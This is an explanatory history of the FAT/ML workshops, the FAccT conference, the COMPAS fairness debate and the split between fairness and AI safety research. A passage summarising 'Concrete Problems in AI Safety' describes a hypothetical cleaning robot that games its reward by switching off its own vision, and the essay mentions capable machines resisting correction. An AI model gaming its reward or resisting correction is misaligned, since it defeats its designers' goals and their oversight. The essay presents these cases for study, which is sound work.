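# The FAT/ML workshops, 2014–2018, and the fairness community's separation from AI safety

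## How did the FAT/ML workshops begin and become a conference?

FAT/ML, short for Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning, was a series of five academic workshops that ran from 2014 to 2018. Its participants studied the effects of using computers to help decide who gets a loan, who gets a job and whom the police visit. In 2018 some of the organisers launched a full conference on the subject, which has become the central venue for this research. It was first called FAT* and has been called FAccT since 2020. Over the same years, AI safety researchers worried about the accidents and catastrophes that very capable AI systems might cause. Both groups studied how machine learning can go wrong, but they grew into two communities that met separately and later quarrelled in public.

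Most of the systems that worried the fairness researchers were classifiers, which are programs that sort cases into classes. Machine learning is a way of building a classifier from past examples instead of hand-written rules. A bank, for example, has records of past borrowers' incomes, debts and postcodes, and of whether they repaid. A learning algorithm searches these records for a formula that predicts repayment from the other details. The bank then uses the formula to estimate each new applicant's chance of repaying, and lends to those above some cut-off. Such a program can discriminate without anyone intending it. If an employer's managers used to turn down black applicants, a classifier trained on its hiring records will tend to turn them down too. Deleting race from the data may not help, because postcodes can indicate race. By 2014, classifiers were used in decisions about credit,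 hiring, schooling, medical care and policing.

In 2014, AI safety was a small field with little presence at machine-learning conferences. Its main concern was that future machines more capable than people in all areas might competently pursue badly specified goals and resist correction. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom made this argument in his book *Superintelligence* that summer, and a few researchers worked on the problem full time at his Future of Humanity Institute and at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley. The workshop book for that December's Neural Information Processing Systems conference, NIPS (2014), lists 37 workshops, none with "safety" in its title. The word does appear, alongside robustness and risk-aversion, in the abstract of a workshop on making decisions with faulty models.

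### Montreal, December 2014

Solon Barocas and Moritz Hardt organised the first FAT/ML workshop, one of the 37 workshops. Barocas was a postdoctoral researcher at Princeton with a doctorate in media, culture and communication, and in 2013 he had helped organise a conference in New York on governing algorithms. Hardt was a researcher at IBM's Almaden laboratory. The one-day workshop took place in a room in the Montreal convention centre on Friday 12 December.

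Their case for the workshop leaned on Washington. At the start of the year President Obama had ordered a 90-day review of "big data", and the White House published the result as *Big Data: Seizing Opportunities, Preserving Values*. Its writers concluded that the technology could do harm beyond the loss of privacy. Automated decisions might discriminate even where nobody meant them to, and people might face an "impenetrable set of algorithms". They wanted more technical expertise to stop discrimination, and more research. "Our workshop takes up this call", Hardt and Barocas wrote in their own call, *Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning*, on the NeurIPS site (the conference has since changed its abbreviation). They put these questions to machine-learning researchers:

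- How can a classifier stay accurate while its makers remove discriminatory biases, and which formal definitions of fairness mean anything?
- How can one design classifiers that are expressive and still easy to interpret?
- Does a classifier remain accurate once the public can see the signal it relies on?
- Are there practical ways to test an existing classifier for compliance with a policy?

The third question is about gaming. If applicants learn that a lender rewards some habit, they may adopt it without becoming any better at repaying. Machine-learning researchers could work on all of these questions, and Hardt and Barocas emphasized this by describing fairness as both a constraint on using machine learning and a source of new computational problems. They were inviting technical people to treat a political worry as part of their job.

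The fullest account of the day comes from Cathy O'Neil, a mathematician who had left a company job in 2011 to study the harm that models do and write a book about it. She sat on the closing panel and reported on the talks in *Fairness, accountability, and transparency in big data models* (2014), a post on her blog mathbabe. Because of two cancelled flights, she missed the first two talks and half of the third, by Hanna Wallach of Microsoft Research.

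Wallach had trained in machine learning and moved into computational social science, the use of statistical and computing methods to study social processes. *Big Data, Machine Learning, and the Social Sciences*, the published version of her talk, divides the subject into data, questions, models and findings. She wanted social scientists to work alongside the people who build models. She argued that ethics, privacy and bias made technical people uneasy because the issues seemed new, but added, in a passage reprinted by The Living Library, that "they're not new to social scientists". O'Neil liked the proposal but doubted that it would spread. Microsoft and Bell Labs had employed social scientists, she wrote, but finance had not and seemed unlikely to start.

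Michael Tschantz then presented experiments that he and Anupam Datta had run on Google's advertising. They started many browsers with no history, so each looked like a new user. They made some of these users "women" and others "men" and kept everything else the same, including the searches. The design resembles a drug trial. Slides they later showed at the US Federal Trade Commission, in the FTC's *Big Data and Algorithms*, list the steps: give an experimental group and a control group different treatments, record the adverts that come back, and run a significance test to see whether chance could explain the difference. The fake men saw far more adverts about jobs paying over $200,000 than the fake women did.

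O'Neil pointed out that these were actually adverts for career coaching, so advertisers might simply have thought men were more likely to pay for it. The experiment could detect the difference but could not show whether Google or the advertiser was responsible. Her other doubts concerned how widely and how long the difference held, rather than whether it existed. Google keeps changing its algorithm, advertisers' budgets come and go, and real people do not browse with a blank history.

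Sorelle Friedler presented work with Carlos Scheidegger and Suresh Venkatasubramanian on data, such as postcodes, that can reveal a person's race. Under US law, a rule has disparate impact when it looks neutral but falls harder on one group than on another. The three had defined precisely when a set of attributes still carries information about race or sex, and they proposed replacing each person's value with a percentile within his or her own group. Suppose a test score of 80 puts a woman ahead of 90 percent of the women, while a man needs 85 to be ahead of 90 percent of the men. After the change both have the value 90, and the classifier never sees the original scores. O'Neil illustrated the method with a mathematics department that wants 40 percent of its graduate students to be women, ranks the men and the women separately, and makes offers from the top of each list. She called it essentially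 affirmative action and considered that an advantage.

Ed Felten and Joshua Kroll asked whether an authority had actually followed a rule, and did not examine the rule's content. They proposed an encrypted paper trail that would let the authority prove it had applied the same algorithm to everybody. O'Neil gave the example of sentencing for drug use, where such a system should expose a court that applied different rules to different people. Lawyers call this kind of equal treatment procedural fairness. A harsh or biased rule would pass the test as long as the authority applied it evenly, so the proposal addresses the "accountability" in the workshop's name more than the "fairness".

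David Robinson and Harlan Yu, who worked in Washington with policy makers and civil-rights groups, gave the last talk, which presented no algorithm. O'Neil credits them with an important part in the White House report that Hardt and Barocas had cited. The discussion turned to how to reach politicians, who hear cherry-picked success stories in committee hearings. People in the room decided that they needed cherry-picked stories of their own, about innocent victims. Nobody seems to have found this out of place, though it was more a campaign tactic than a scientific conclusion.

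On the closing panel, Foster Provost of New York University described a program that explains a complicated model's output. If a model uses someone's Facebook "likes" to predict that he is gay, the program lists the likes that contributed most. Rayid Ghani, who ran a data-science fellowship in Chicago, talked about a system to warn teachers about students who might drop out, and how open it should be. People in the room then argued over whether credit-scoring models should be open source.

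O'Neil wrote that the attendees included people from law, computer science and policy, along with "tons of nerds". The speakers she heard were mostly computer scientists from universities and Microsoft, and Robinson and Yu provided most of the policy perspective. She wrote that when she started working on these questions three years earlier, nobody else was thinking about them, as far as she knew. Wallach's remark about social scientists suggests that there was already an older literature on these questions, and that machine-learning researchers had now begun to meet to discuss them.

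### Five workshops

| Year | Date and place | Host event |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 12 December, Montreal | NIPS |
| 2015 | 11 July, Lille | ICML |
| 2016 | 18 November, New York | Data Transparency Lab conference |
| 2017 | August, Halifax | KDD |
| 2018 | 14–15 July, Stockholm | ICML |

The workshops also met outside NeurIPS and ICML, the International Conference on Machine Learning. In 2016 the workshop ran beside a non-academic event on data transparency, and in 2017 it went to KDD, the leading conference on data mining. The evidence for the 2017 location is indirect. SoGood's *Related events* lists a fourth FAT/ML workshop for that year, and *The Authority of "Fair" in Machine Learning* (2017), a paper on how to decide what counts as fair, has KDD and Nova Scotia in its venue line. Fairness was no longer a marginal subject at KDD, where the computer scientist Cynthia Dwork gave a keynote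 that year titled "What's Fair?", according to ACM's *KDD 2017 Showcases the Latest in Data Science and Machine Learning* (2017).

The group of organisers grew from two to seven in 2015. That year's call for papers, which the Slovenian blog Podatkovje reprinted as *cfp. Workshop on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning* (2015), lists Barocas and Hardt with Friedler, Kroll, Scheidegger, Venkatasubramanian and Wallach. All five newcomers had presented or co-written work on the Montreal programme. The organisers asked for four-page papers and let authors publish the same work elsewhere afterwards. They also added a question with no computational answer, about what machine-learning researchers owe to the people whose lives their models affect.

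Alan Mislove and a colleague started a workshop on Data and Algorithmic Transparency (DAT), scheduled for the day after FAT/ML in New York. According to Princeton CITP's announcement, *The workshop on Data and Algorithmic Transparency*, FAT/ML was for techniques that developers could use to make their own systems fairer, while DAT was for studying existing systems from the outside, as Tschantz and Datta had done with Google.

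By the last workshop the organisers had grown more doubtful about their own tools. In the call for FAT/ML (2018) they still wanted formal criteria, but they now also asked how the criteria trade off against one another, which researchers had disputed since 2016. They especially emphasised causes, because a model that only predicts an outcome gives little guidance on how to change it. Their new questions included who should decide what is fair once fairness becomes a machine's objective, and whether turning fairness into a computational problem is itself dangerous.

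In Stockholm, FAT/ML was part of a federation with three workshops on interpretable and explainable AI. According to IJCAI's *Workshops*, the federation met in room A3 on the Saturday morning, while a workshop in room A7 covered how to specify goals for reinforcement learning, one of the central questions of AI safety.

### From FAT* to FAccT

By then the stand-alone conference had met, on 23 and 24 February 2018 at New York University's law school, with Barocas as general chair. The organisers of FAT* (2018) expected more than 450 people and presented the conference as building on FAT/ML, DAT and workshops on recommender systems and on ethics in language processing. Benthall (2018) explained in *Critical reflections on FAT* 2018* that the asterisk is a programmer's wildcard, which stands for any ending, so machine learning was now only one of the possible endings. FAT/ML met for its fifth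 and last time five months after the conference.

A committee of 46 chose 17 papers and six tutorials. The two keynote speakers were Latanya Sweeney, a professor of government and technology, and Deborah Hellman, a professor of law. The committee gave one prize to a mathematical paper on the trade-off between fairness and accuracy, and the other to a case study of a risk-prediction tool for child-protection calls in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Friedler, by then a co-chair of the programme committee, said the case study's mix of statistics and social context was what the organisers hoped to encourage.

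By January 2019 the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main professional society in computing, was the conference's affiliate and publisher, according to the FAccT by-laws (2023). How much of the programme should go to other disciplines remained unsettled. FAccT's list of committees shows that law, policy and critical analysis shared one of eight tracks at the 2019 meeting in Atlanta. For the Barcelona meeting, the chairs of ACM FAT* (2020) appointed separate selection committees for computer science, for law, and for the social sciences and humanities, though they still described the programme as centred on computer science. A member of the social-science committee explained the reasoning in a message to internet researchers, *Look out for the FAT*2020 CfP*, saying that critical scholars had shown that fairness in social institutions needs more than "a computational tweak".

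The Barcelona conference also had a new kind of session called CRAFT, for Critiquing and Rethinking Accountability, Fairness and Transparency. In *Critiquing and rethinking at ACM FAT 2020*, Shin (2020), who had attended every meeting since the first, saw it as an attempt to open a discussion among people with different stakes in the subject. Sessions included "When Not to Design, Build, or Deploy", "Centering Disability Perspectives" and "Burn, Dream and Reboot!". Participants could now discuss whether to build a classifier at all, whereas just over five years earlier the organisers had asked how to build a fair one.

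The name changed at the same time. The organisers had announced in 2019 that it would, as Veale noted in the call for papers *The 2020 ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAT*)*. The by-laws date the switch to FAccT to 25 January 2020, two days before the Barcelona meeting opened, while the conference's historical note puts it just after the meeting.

New tracks did not quickly change the balance of the papers. In *Four Years of FAccT* (2022), Laufer, Jain and colleagues examined the 224 papers and abstracts from 2018 to 2021 and found that machine learning and quantitative work on fairness crowded out broader questions of policy and governance. They also surveyed authors, reviewers and organisers, but only 60 of the 918 people they wrote to replied. Three quarters of the respondents had a scientific or technical background and 39 percent had one in the humanities,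 social sciences or arts, with some claiming both. Respondents complained of a lack of inclusivity and of outsized ties to industry. The low response rate means these complaints may come mostly from people who cared enough to answer, but it does not affect the findings about the papers' topics.

FAccT 2026, the ninth meeting, returned to Montreal. It received a record 985 submissions, up from 812 the year before, and accepted 325. Of the accepted papers, 115 were about evaluating systems, 78 about people's experiences of them, 40 about power and practice, 30 about law and policy, and 30 about philosophical foundations. The other 32 were mainly about building or deploying systems, which had been FAT/ML's speciality.

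The programme chairs speak of a "big tent", and the 2027 FAccT call for papers now lists value alignment and "sociotechnical approaches to AI safety" among its topics. The call also excludes work that doesn't engage deeply with the social side of computing, and work "focused on purely hypothetical concerns". Reviewers could read that last phrase as excluding a good deal of research on the risks of systems that nobody has built yet.

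## What did the workshop researchers learn about fairness?

At the first FAT/ML workshop, Hardt and Barocas asked which formal definitions of fairness are meaningful. By late 2016 researchers had proved that several reasonable definitions conflict, so a program that satisfies one will usually violate another. The proofs grew out of a public argument about COMPAS, a program that scores criminal defendants on how likely they are to reoffend.

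### The argument over COMPAS

The argument began in May 2016, when the non-profit newsroom ProPublica published *Machine Bias*. The article accused COMPAS, a program that the company Northpointe sold to courts and jails, of bias against black defendants. In Broward County, Florida, most defendants answered the COMPAS questionnaire when they arrived in jail and received a score from 1 to 10, which the county used mainly to decide whether to release them before trial. ProPublica's reporters obtained the scores from 2013 and 2014 through a public records request and matched them with criminal records by name and date of birth to see who was arrested again within two years.

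In ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, the reporters counted any score above 4, which COMPAS labels medium or high risk, as a flag. They had two years of records for 7,214 people, most of them black or white:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Share who reoffended (base rate) | 51% | 39% |
| Share flagged, among those who did not reoffend (false positive rate) | 45% | 23% |
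| Share missed, among those who reoffended (false negative rate) | 28% | 48% |
| Share who reoffended, among those flagged (precision) | 63% | 59% |

The reporters based their case on two error rates. Among people who did not reoffend, COMPAS had flagged black defendants nearly twice as often as white ones. Among people who did, it had failed to flag white defendants far more often than black ones. When the reporters counted only scores of 8 and above as flags, COMPAS had wrongly flagged black defendants three times as often as white ones.

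Northpointe based its reply on the last row. Flagged defendants of both races went on to reoffend at similar rates, so a judge could read a flag the same way whatever the defendant's race, and the company considered that fair. *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, a rejoinder by other researchers on the federal courts' website, went further and concluded that ProPublica's statistics were faulty and had failed to show any racial bias in COMPAS.

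In *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, Barenstein (2019) found that ProPublica had misapplied its two-year cut-off and so kept too many reoffenders in its data. Correcting the mistake lowers the overall reoffending rate from 45.1 to 36.2 percent and changes the precision figures, but it barely affects the false positive and false negative rates, which were ProPublica's main evidence. A harder problem is that the data record arrests rather than crimes. If the police arrest black people more readily for the same conduct, the measured base rate for black defendants is too high by an unknown amount. ProPublica quotes Canadian researchers who raised a similar possibility about another risk score.

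### Why the definitions conflict

The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova explained in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2016) how both sides could be right about the numbers. The definition Northpointe relied on, equal precision, comes from educational and psychological testing. She showed that a tool that meets this definition can still have much harsher effects on one group when the groups reoffend at different rates.

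Her result follows from counting. Take a group of N people with base rate p. It contains N × p reoffenders, and the tool catches all of them except the share given by the false negative rate. For each correct flag there are (1−precision)/precision wrong ones, which gives the number of people wrongly flagged. Dividing by N × (1−p), the number who do not reoffend, gives the false positive rate:

false positive rate = [p/(1−p)] × [(1−precision)/precision] × (1−false negative rate)

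If two groups have the same precision and the same false negative rate, everything on the right is equal except p. The group with the higher base rate must then have the higher false positive rate. Suppose that a tool catches 70 percent of reoffenders in each of two groups and has 70 percent precision in both:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Reoffenders | 500 | 300 |
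| Correctly flagged | 350 | 210 |
| Wrongly flagged | 150 | 90 |
| Non-reoffenders | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 30% | about 13% |

A harmless person in Group A is more than twice as likely to be flagged as a harmless person in Group B, even though the tool treats the groups identically by two sensible measures. The designer can close this gap only by creating a gap on another measure. Flagging 210 harmless people in Group B instead of 90 would raise its false positive rate to 30 percent, but then only half of the people flagged in Group B would be reoffenders, compared with 70 percent in Group A. Alternatively, the designer could flag far fewer people in Group A, but lowering its false positive rate to 13 percent with precision unchanged would mean catching only 30 percent of its reoffenders.

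ProPublica's counts fit the same formula. The difference in base rates alone would have made the false positive rate for black defendants about 1.6 times the rate for white defendants. The actual ratio was 1.9, mainly because COMPAS also flagged a larger share of black reoffenders than of white ones. Some disparity in false positive rates was therefore unavoidable if Northpointe wanted COMPAS to have equal precision and equal false negative rates, but its false negative rates were unequal too.

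Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that express a probability, such as a 70 percent chance of reoffending. They considered three conditions:

- Calibration within groups: of the people in each group who receive a score of 70 percent, 70 percent do reoffend, and likewise for every other score.
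- Balance for the negative class: people who do not reoffend have the same average score in both groups.
- Balance for the positive class: people who do reoffend have the same average score in both groups.

Calibration resembles Northpointe's standard, and the two balance conditions generalise ProPublica's. Simple algebra shows why calibration conflicts with the balance conditions. If the scores are calibrated, a group's average score equals its base rate p. If its reoffenders have an average score of x and its other members an average of y, then p = px + (1−p)y, which rearranges to y = [p/(1−p)] × (1−x). The balance conditions require x and y to be the same in both groups. When the base rates differ, the equation can hold for both groups only if x is 1 and y is 0, meaning the scores predict everyone's behaviour perfectly.

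Scores can therefore meet all three conditions only if prediction is perfect or base rates are equal. With equal base rates, even a tool that gives everyone the same score meets all three, though it would not help a judge. There is a further exception for yes-or-no flags, because a tool that never flags anyone wrongly has a false positive rate of zero in every group, even if it misses some reoffenders. COMPAS was nowhere near any of these cases. Relaxing the conditions slightly is not enough either, because Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that scores can come close to meeting all three only where prediction is nearly perfect or base rates are nearly equal.

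The theorem applies to any method of scoring risk, so replacing the program with a human judge who estimates risks would not remove the conflict.

Raghavan's CV (2022) lists a talk on this paper at FAT/ML in New York on 18 November 2016. Chouldechova had released her paper the month before, but it is less clear whether she presented it there.

### From formulas to institutions

The proofs showed that researchers had to choose between definitions of fairness, but gave no grounds for choosing. Kleinberg and colleagues expressly declined to recommend one. Some researchers turned to studying how these tools were used in practice. Chouldechova co-wrote a study of child-protection calls that won a prize at the first FAT* conference. FAccT's programme lists it in the same session as two technical papers on fair classifiers and a paper on lessons from political philosophy.

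Others doubted that choosing a definition was the right task. Green and Hu (2018), in *The Myth in the Methodology*, argued that a program can meet a formal definition without being fair. They presented the paper in Stockholm at the workshop Machine Learning: The Debates, during the ICML conference that also hosted the last FAT/ML. They criticized the maxim that a program should treat similar people similarly. Almost everyone can agree to it, they pointed out, because it leaves open which people count as similar, which is usually what people disagree about.

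They objected that statistical definitions of fairness only compare groups. COMPAS made many mistakes about defendants of both races, and a person may have a claim against an error-prone tool even if it is equally error-prone for everybody. Comparing error rates also cannot show whether the tool's purpose is just. A criminal sentence is meant to deter crime, rehabilitate the offender, deliver a just punishment and keep a dangerous person off the streets, but only the last aim has good data behind it. A court that adopts a risk score may therefore give that aim more weight without anyone having debated the change.

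Green and Hu also disliked the phrase "impossibility of fairness", which people had begun to use for the 2016 results. The mathematicians had shown only that three particular statistics cannot all balance. A reader who thought they had proved fairness impossible might conclude that every choice is as good as any other. The theorems also take the difference in base rates as given, whereas Green and Hu attributed it to centuries of discrimination. If a reform lowered reoffending among black defendants, a program trained on older records would overestimate their risk.

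This criticism weakens the idea that engineers could certify a program as fair by checking a formula. The mathematics still holds, and the statistics are still useful, since ProPublica needed them to find the disparity. Green and Hu wanted democratic deliberation to count for as much as technical analysis in designing and adopting such tools. Their proposal changes little for a busy judge who has a COMPAS score to consider.

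In 2019 the legal scholar Andrew Selbst and his co-authors used the term "framing trap" for the mistake of leaving an algorithm's surroundings, such as the organisation that will use it, out of the problem in order to have a clean technical question. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan (2025) cites a study from Kentucky as an example. When the state introduced risk scores for bail, white defendants benefited more than black defendants because judges in mostly white rural counties relaxed bail more than judges in racially mixed cities. Within any one county, the two races gained about equally. A researcher who checked only the scores' error rates would have missed this.

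Researchers at Microsoft ran into more practical problems. On a Microsoft Research podcast (2025), Wallach and her colleague Jenn Wortman Vaughan recalled hiring an intern, Ken Holstein, to help design software for checking the fairness of predictive models. Holstein began by interviewing people who built AI products at Microsoft and elsewhere. Many of them were working on something other than predictions about people, such as language, where the standard fairness measures didn't fit. Those who did want to use the measures often had trouble collecting the data they needed. To compare false positive rates by race, for example, a company has to know the race of the people it is judging.

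The researchers dropped their original plan and published a paper in 2019 on the gap between research and practice. Wallach had helped organise FAT/ML, so the findings were partly about her own community's work. She describes the academics of the time as "super focused" on simple quantitative measures. The interviews show that a definition could be mathematically sound and still go unused, though they do not show how many companies had these problems.

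### A former insider's verdict

Narayanan has given the most sweeping judgement of the effort. He wrote the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning* with Barocas and Hardt, the two founders of FAT/ML, and calls the work "a half-decade-long exercise in disillusionment". He then moved to other subjects. His essay, dated August 2025, appeared in a 2026 collection on the ethics of AI. It covers programs that make decisions about people, using mostly American examples, and leaves out generative AI.

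He begins with a puzzle. Computer scientists, lawyers, philosophers, journalists, civil-rights groups and progressive politicians do not usually form a lasting alliance, and people had many possible objections to automated decisions besides unfairness. In his account the members shared a belief that technology should serve justice and not only profit. Fairness became their common cause because it offered something different to each of them:

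- Computer scientists and statisticians got a tidy problem that they could solve without studying the organisation around the program.
- Legal scholars got new puzzles in a well-established body of law, since it was unclear how the rules against discrimination in jobs and credit applied to software.
- Journalists got a story that readers understood at once. Academics argued at length over whether unequal error rates matter, but this had little effect on what the public thought of COMPAS.
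- Civil-rights groups and scholars of inequality got fresh attention for old injustices, partly because it is easier to measure bias in one central program than in thousands of separate human decisions.

Fairness also seemed to offer a way around politics. Americans fight bitterly over redistribution, but applying existing discrimination law to a new kind of software sounds like a job for experts. Narayanan thinks this was an illusion, because deciding how strongly to correct a disparity depends on values. He recalls Barocas warning in 2017 that many fairness methods might be affirmative action in disguise and would meet resistance once people noticed. O'Neil had already noticed the resemblance to affirmative action in Montreal in 2014, and she approved of it.

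Companies found talk of fairness much less threatening than demands for deeper reform. According to Narayanan, they adopted a weaker version of it, as "AI ethics" or "responsible AI", which they could satisfy with vague principles and technical adjustments.

He judges the movement "only minimally effective" at preventing harm from automated decisions. His main example is hiring software. Vendors advertise that their products have passed bias audits, but as far as he knows, none has let outsiders check whether the products can predict who will do a job well. Journalists testing Retorio, which rates applicants from videos, found that digitally adding a bookshelf or a pair of glasses to the same video sharply raised the score. A program that assigned scores at random could pass a bias audit, since it would treat every group alike. Employers mostly use such tests on applicants for shop and call-centre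 jobs, so poorer people bear most of the indignity. A fairness measure applied to one program at a time cannot capture that.

Narayanan similarly asks whether using COMPAS would be just even if ProPublica had found no racial disparity. A county would still be jailing people for crimes they had not yet committed, and the old dispute over whether that is just has nothing to do with comparing groups.

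Narayanan grants the movement some successes. Facebook changed how it delivers adverts to reduce disparities, although he points to later outside research on how well this worked. Amazon scrapped a program for screening CVs after finding it was biased against women. Police in Britain altered a tool for assessing offenders over concern that it flagged too many people from poorer neighbourhoods. Narayanan credits public scrutiny and legal pressure for these changes and calls the community's persistence in applying them a notable achievement. The community also helped turn the idea that algorithms can be biased from a fringe notion into a near-consensus within a few years.

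Narayanan argues that most other cases had causes that a fairer algorithm could not fix. Sometimes the institution itself was broken. Sometimes people had no way to appeal, as in the Netherlands, where the government used an automated system to accuse families of welfare fraud, and the scandal brought down the cabinet in 2021. Other cases were political. In 2016 Amazon chose neighbourhoods for free same-day delivery based on cost, and a black resident's chance of living in one was less than half that of a white resident. Narayanan thinks democratic politics should decide how much of American history a delivery company should have to make up for, and he faults the fairness community for neglecting public opinion.

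Narayanan's verdict may be too harsh because it rests on examples rather than a count of harms. When a company finds a disparity in a program and fixes it before release, there is no scandal and seldom any publication, so he would have trouble seeing such successes. He concedes that it is also difficult to test whether modest fixes delay deeper reform. Wallach and Wortman Vaughan, who stayed in the field, remember its influence more warmly, though they were not replying to Narayanan. On the Microsoft Research podcast, Wortman Vaughan says that their work fed directly into company policy. But they are describing their own employer, and Narayanan would want to know what the policy changed for the people it affected.

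His remedy is to study whole "algorithmic bureaucracies", which include the officials, rules and rights of appeal as well as the program. He still wants to use numbers, and he admires a study in which Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson asked people to choose between being the victim of certain crimes and spending various lengths of time in jail. People dreaded even short jail stays so much that, by their own valuation, only an extremely high risk of serious crime could justify locking up a defendant before trial. Stevenson and Mayson concluded that no existing risk tool could identify defendants who posed that much risk, whatever its error rates for each race.

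## Why did fairness and AI safety form separate communities?

The fairness and AI safety communities were separate from the start. The questions in the first FAT/ML call, in 2014, were about classifiers already in use, not machines more capable than people. Weeks after that workshop, in January 2015, researchers worried about such machines met in Puerto Rico. *Activism by the AI Community* (2020), a review of campaigns by AI researchers, calls the meeting a landmark. In 2015, about 8,600 people signed an open letter on making AI robust and beneficial. The Center for Human-Compatible AI opened in August 2016, and a conference at Asilomar in California produced a set of AI principles in January 2017.

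The two groups could still have merged, since they often attended the same conferences. AI safety had no conference of its own as late as 2021, according to *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* (2021), but its researchers regularly held workshops at NeurIPS and ICML, which had also hosted FAT/ML. Around 2016, at least one observer thought a merger had begun.

### One project or two?

In June 2016, a month after ProPublica's article on COMPAS, six researchers from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published a list of research problems that became a founding text of technical AI safety. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, wrote about accidents, by which they meant harm that a system's designers did not intend. They illustrated five problems with an imaginary office-cleaning robot:

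- Negative side effects: the robot knocks over a vase because that lets it clean faster.
- Reward hacking: its designers reward it for an office free of messes, so it switches off its own vision and finds none.
- Scalable oversight: it should throw away sweet wrappers and keep mobile phones, but it cannot ask the owner about every object.
- Safe exploration: it should try out new ways of mopping without ever putting a wet mop in an electrical socket.
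- Distributional shift: habits that it learned in an office may be dangerous in a factory.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" mentions fairness only briefly, in its introduction and near its end. In the introduction, Amodei and colleagues "strongly support" work on fairness, privacy, security, economics and policy, then turn to accidents as "another class of problem". Near the end, under the heading "Related Problems in Safety", they give fairness one line and six references, and they expect "fruitful intersection" between such topics and their own. The same part of the paper covers Bostrom's institute in Oxford and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose work they consider more philosophical than theirs. They evidently saw both the fairness researchers' work and the futurists' work as related to their own.

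The writer Brian Christian began full-time work that year on *The Alignment Problem*, a book for which he interviewed about 100 people. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, *Brian Christian on the alignment problem* (Wiblin and Harris, 2021), he recalled that in 2016 he "saw these two communities really colliding". He suspected that both were working on the same project of making machine-learning systems do what people want, whether the system was a simple formula for parole recommendations or an enormous language model. About half of the people he asked agreed, including Dario Amodei, who told him that people underappreciated how closely the problems were related, even at a technical level.

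Christian recalled these conversations almost five years later, after publishing a book based on the idea, and he did not say how opinion differed between the two communities. His account is good evidence that people discussed a merger in 2016, but weak evidence of how many wanted one.

The technical case for treating fairness and AI safety as a single project is that both deal with a gap between what designers want and what they can measure. Arrests are an imperfect measure of crime, so a program can predict them very well and still misjudge people in heavily policed neighbourhoods. Similarly, the cleaning robot's designers want a clean office but reward the robot for something slightly different. Other safety problems on the list also arise in fairness work. Green and Hu warned that a program trained on old records would overestimate black defendants' risk after a successful reform, which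 is an example of distributional shift. An employer who must wait years to learn whether a recruit was any good has a problem of scalable oversight.

An accident in Amodei and colleagues' sense requires a designer with sound intentions and a system that fails to carry them out. Many complaints about fairness concern the intentions themselves. A lender's program may do exactly what the lender wants and still shut out a poor neighbourhood, and a better method of specifying the lender's goal would only make the program more effective. The five problems also don't involve comparing groups of people, so a system that harmed every group at the same rate would be unsafe but still fair by most statistical definitions.

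Wiblin raised a similar difficulty when Christian described climate change as an alignment problem because societies had pursued growth and left sea levels out of the goal. Wiblin said that people had known about this mismatch for ages, and that it persisted because some groups profited from it. Christian called the point "totally fair", and it applies at least as well to discrimination.

*What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) found that defining AI safety as any work that aims to reduce harm from AI conflicts with how safety researchers and organisations think and talk about their field. That definition would automatically include fairness research. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) paired three of the five problems in the original framework with a real deployment each, and looked for difficulties that the framework did not adequately address. The two fields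 seem to share a project when a measurement has gone wrong, but better engineering does not help much when people disagree about whose goals a system should serve.

### Why they stayed apart

One common explanation is that the two fields started from different kinds of evidence. Fairness researchers had cases of apparent discrimination to examine, whereas AI safety researchers had an argument about machines that did not yet exist. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) found this contrast in the titles and abstracts of 3,550 papers. The AI ethics papers dealt with injustice and tangible harms, and the AI safety papers dealt mostly with anticipated risks. But the ethics papers came from two conferences and most of the safety papers came from selected laboratories and researchers, which probably made the contrast stronger.

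The contrast between present and future concerns was also less sharp in the founding years. The White House report that prompted FAT/ML warned about what automated decisions might do, while Amodei and colleagues wanted problems "ready for experimentation today" and complained that extreme scenarios led to speculative discussion.

A disagreement about the future of AI may matter more. According to *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023), people in AI safety generally expect continued progress to eventually produce agents that nobody can control, while people in AI ethics consider this negligibly likely in the foreseeable future, if it is possible at all. Someone who holds the second view will see money spent on addressing the danger as wasted, and may suspect the motives of those who spend it.

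The communities also studied different systems. Amodei and colleagues thought accidents would matter more as reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) improved, environments became more complex, and machines acted with less supervision. By comparison, they wrote, systems that only make recommendations to people, such as speech systems, "typically have relatively limited potential to cause harm". Few people at FAT/ML would have accepted that claim. COMPAS also only makes recommendations, and ProPublica had just reported that it erred differently for black and white defendants.

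The difference in the systems they studied explains the communities' early distance better than their later hostility. By 2023 both were studying large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. If that difference had been the main thing keeping them apart, they should have been getting closer by then, but they were quarrelling in the newspapers.

Bristow and colleagues also point to differences in disciplines and values. They trace AI ethics to research on algorithmic bias, critical theory and the social study of science, and AI safety to mid-century control theory and a community that aims to prevent human extinction. They describe the values of AI safety as mainly utilitarian. A utilitarian who adds up everyone's welfare, including future generations', may care more about a small chance of extinction than about certain harm to thousands of rejected borrowers. In their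 account, AI ethics gives priority to people who are already badly off, and so to the borrowers.

These values probably did divide people, but explaining the split by discipline doesn't fit the dates well. The speakers O'Neil heard at the first FAT/ML were mostly computer scientists, and *Concrete Problems* also came mostly from computer scientists. Separate selection committees for law and the humanities did not appear until 2020. Bristow and colleagues' account is also a later one that relies heavily on press articles, blogs and social media posts, many from the quarrels of 2023.

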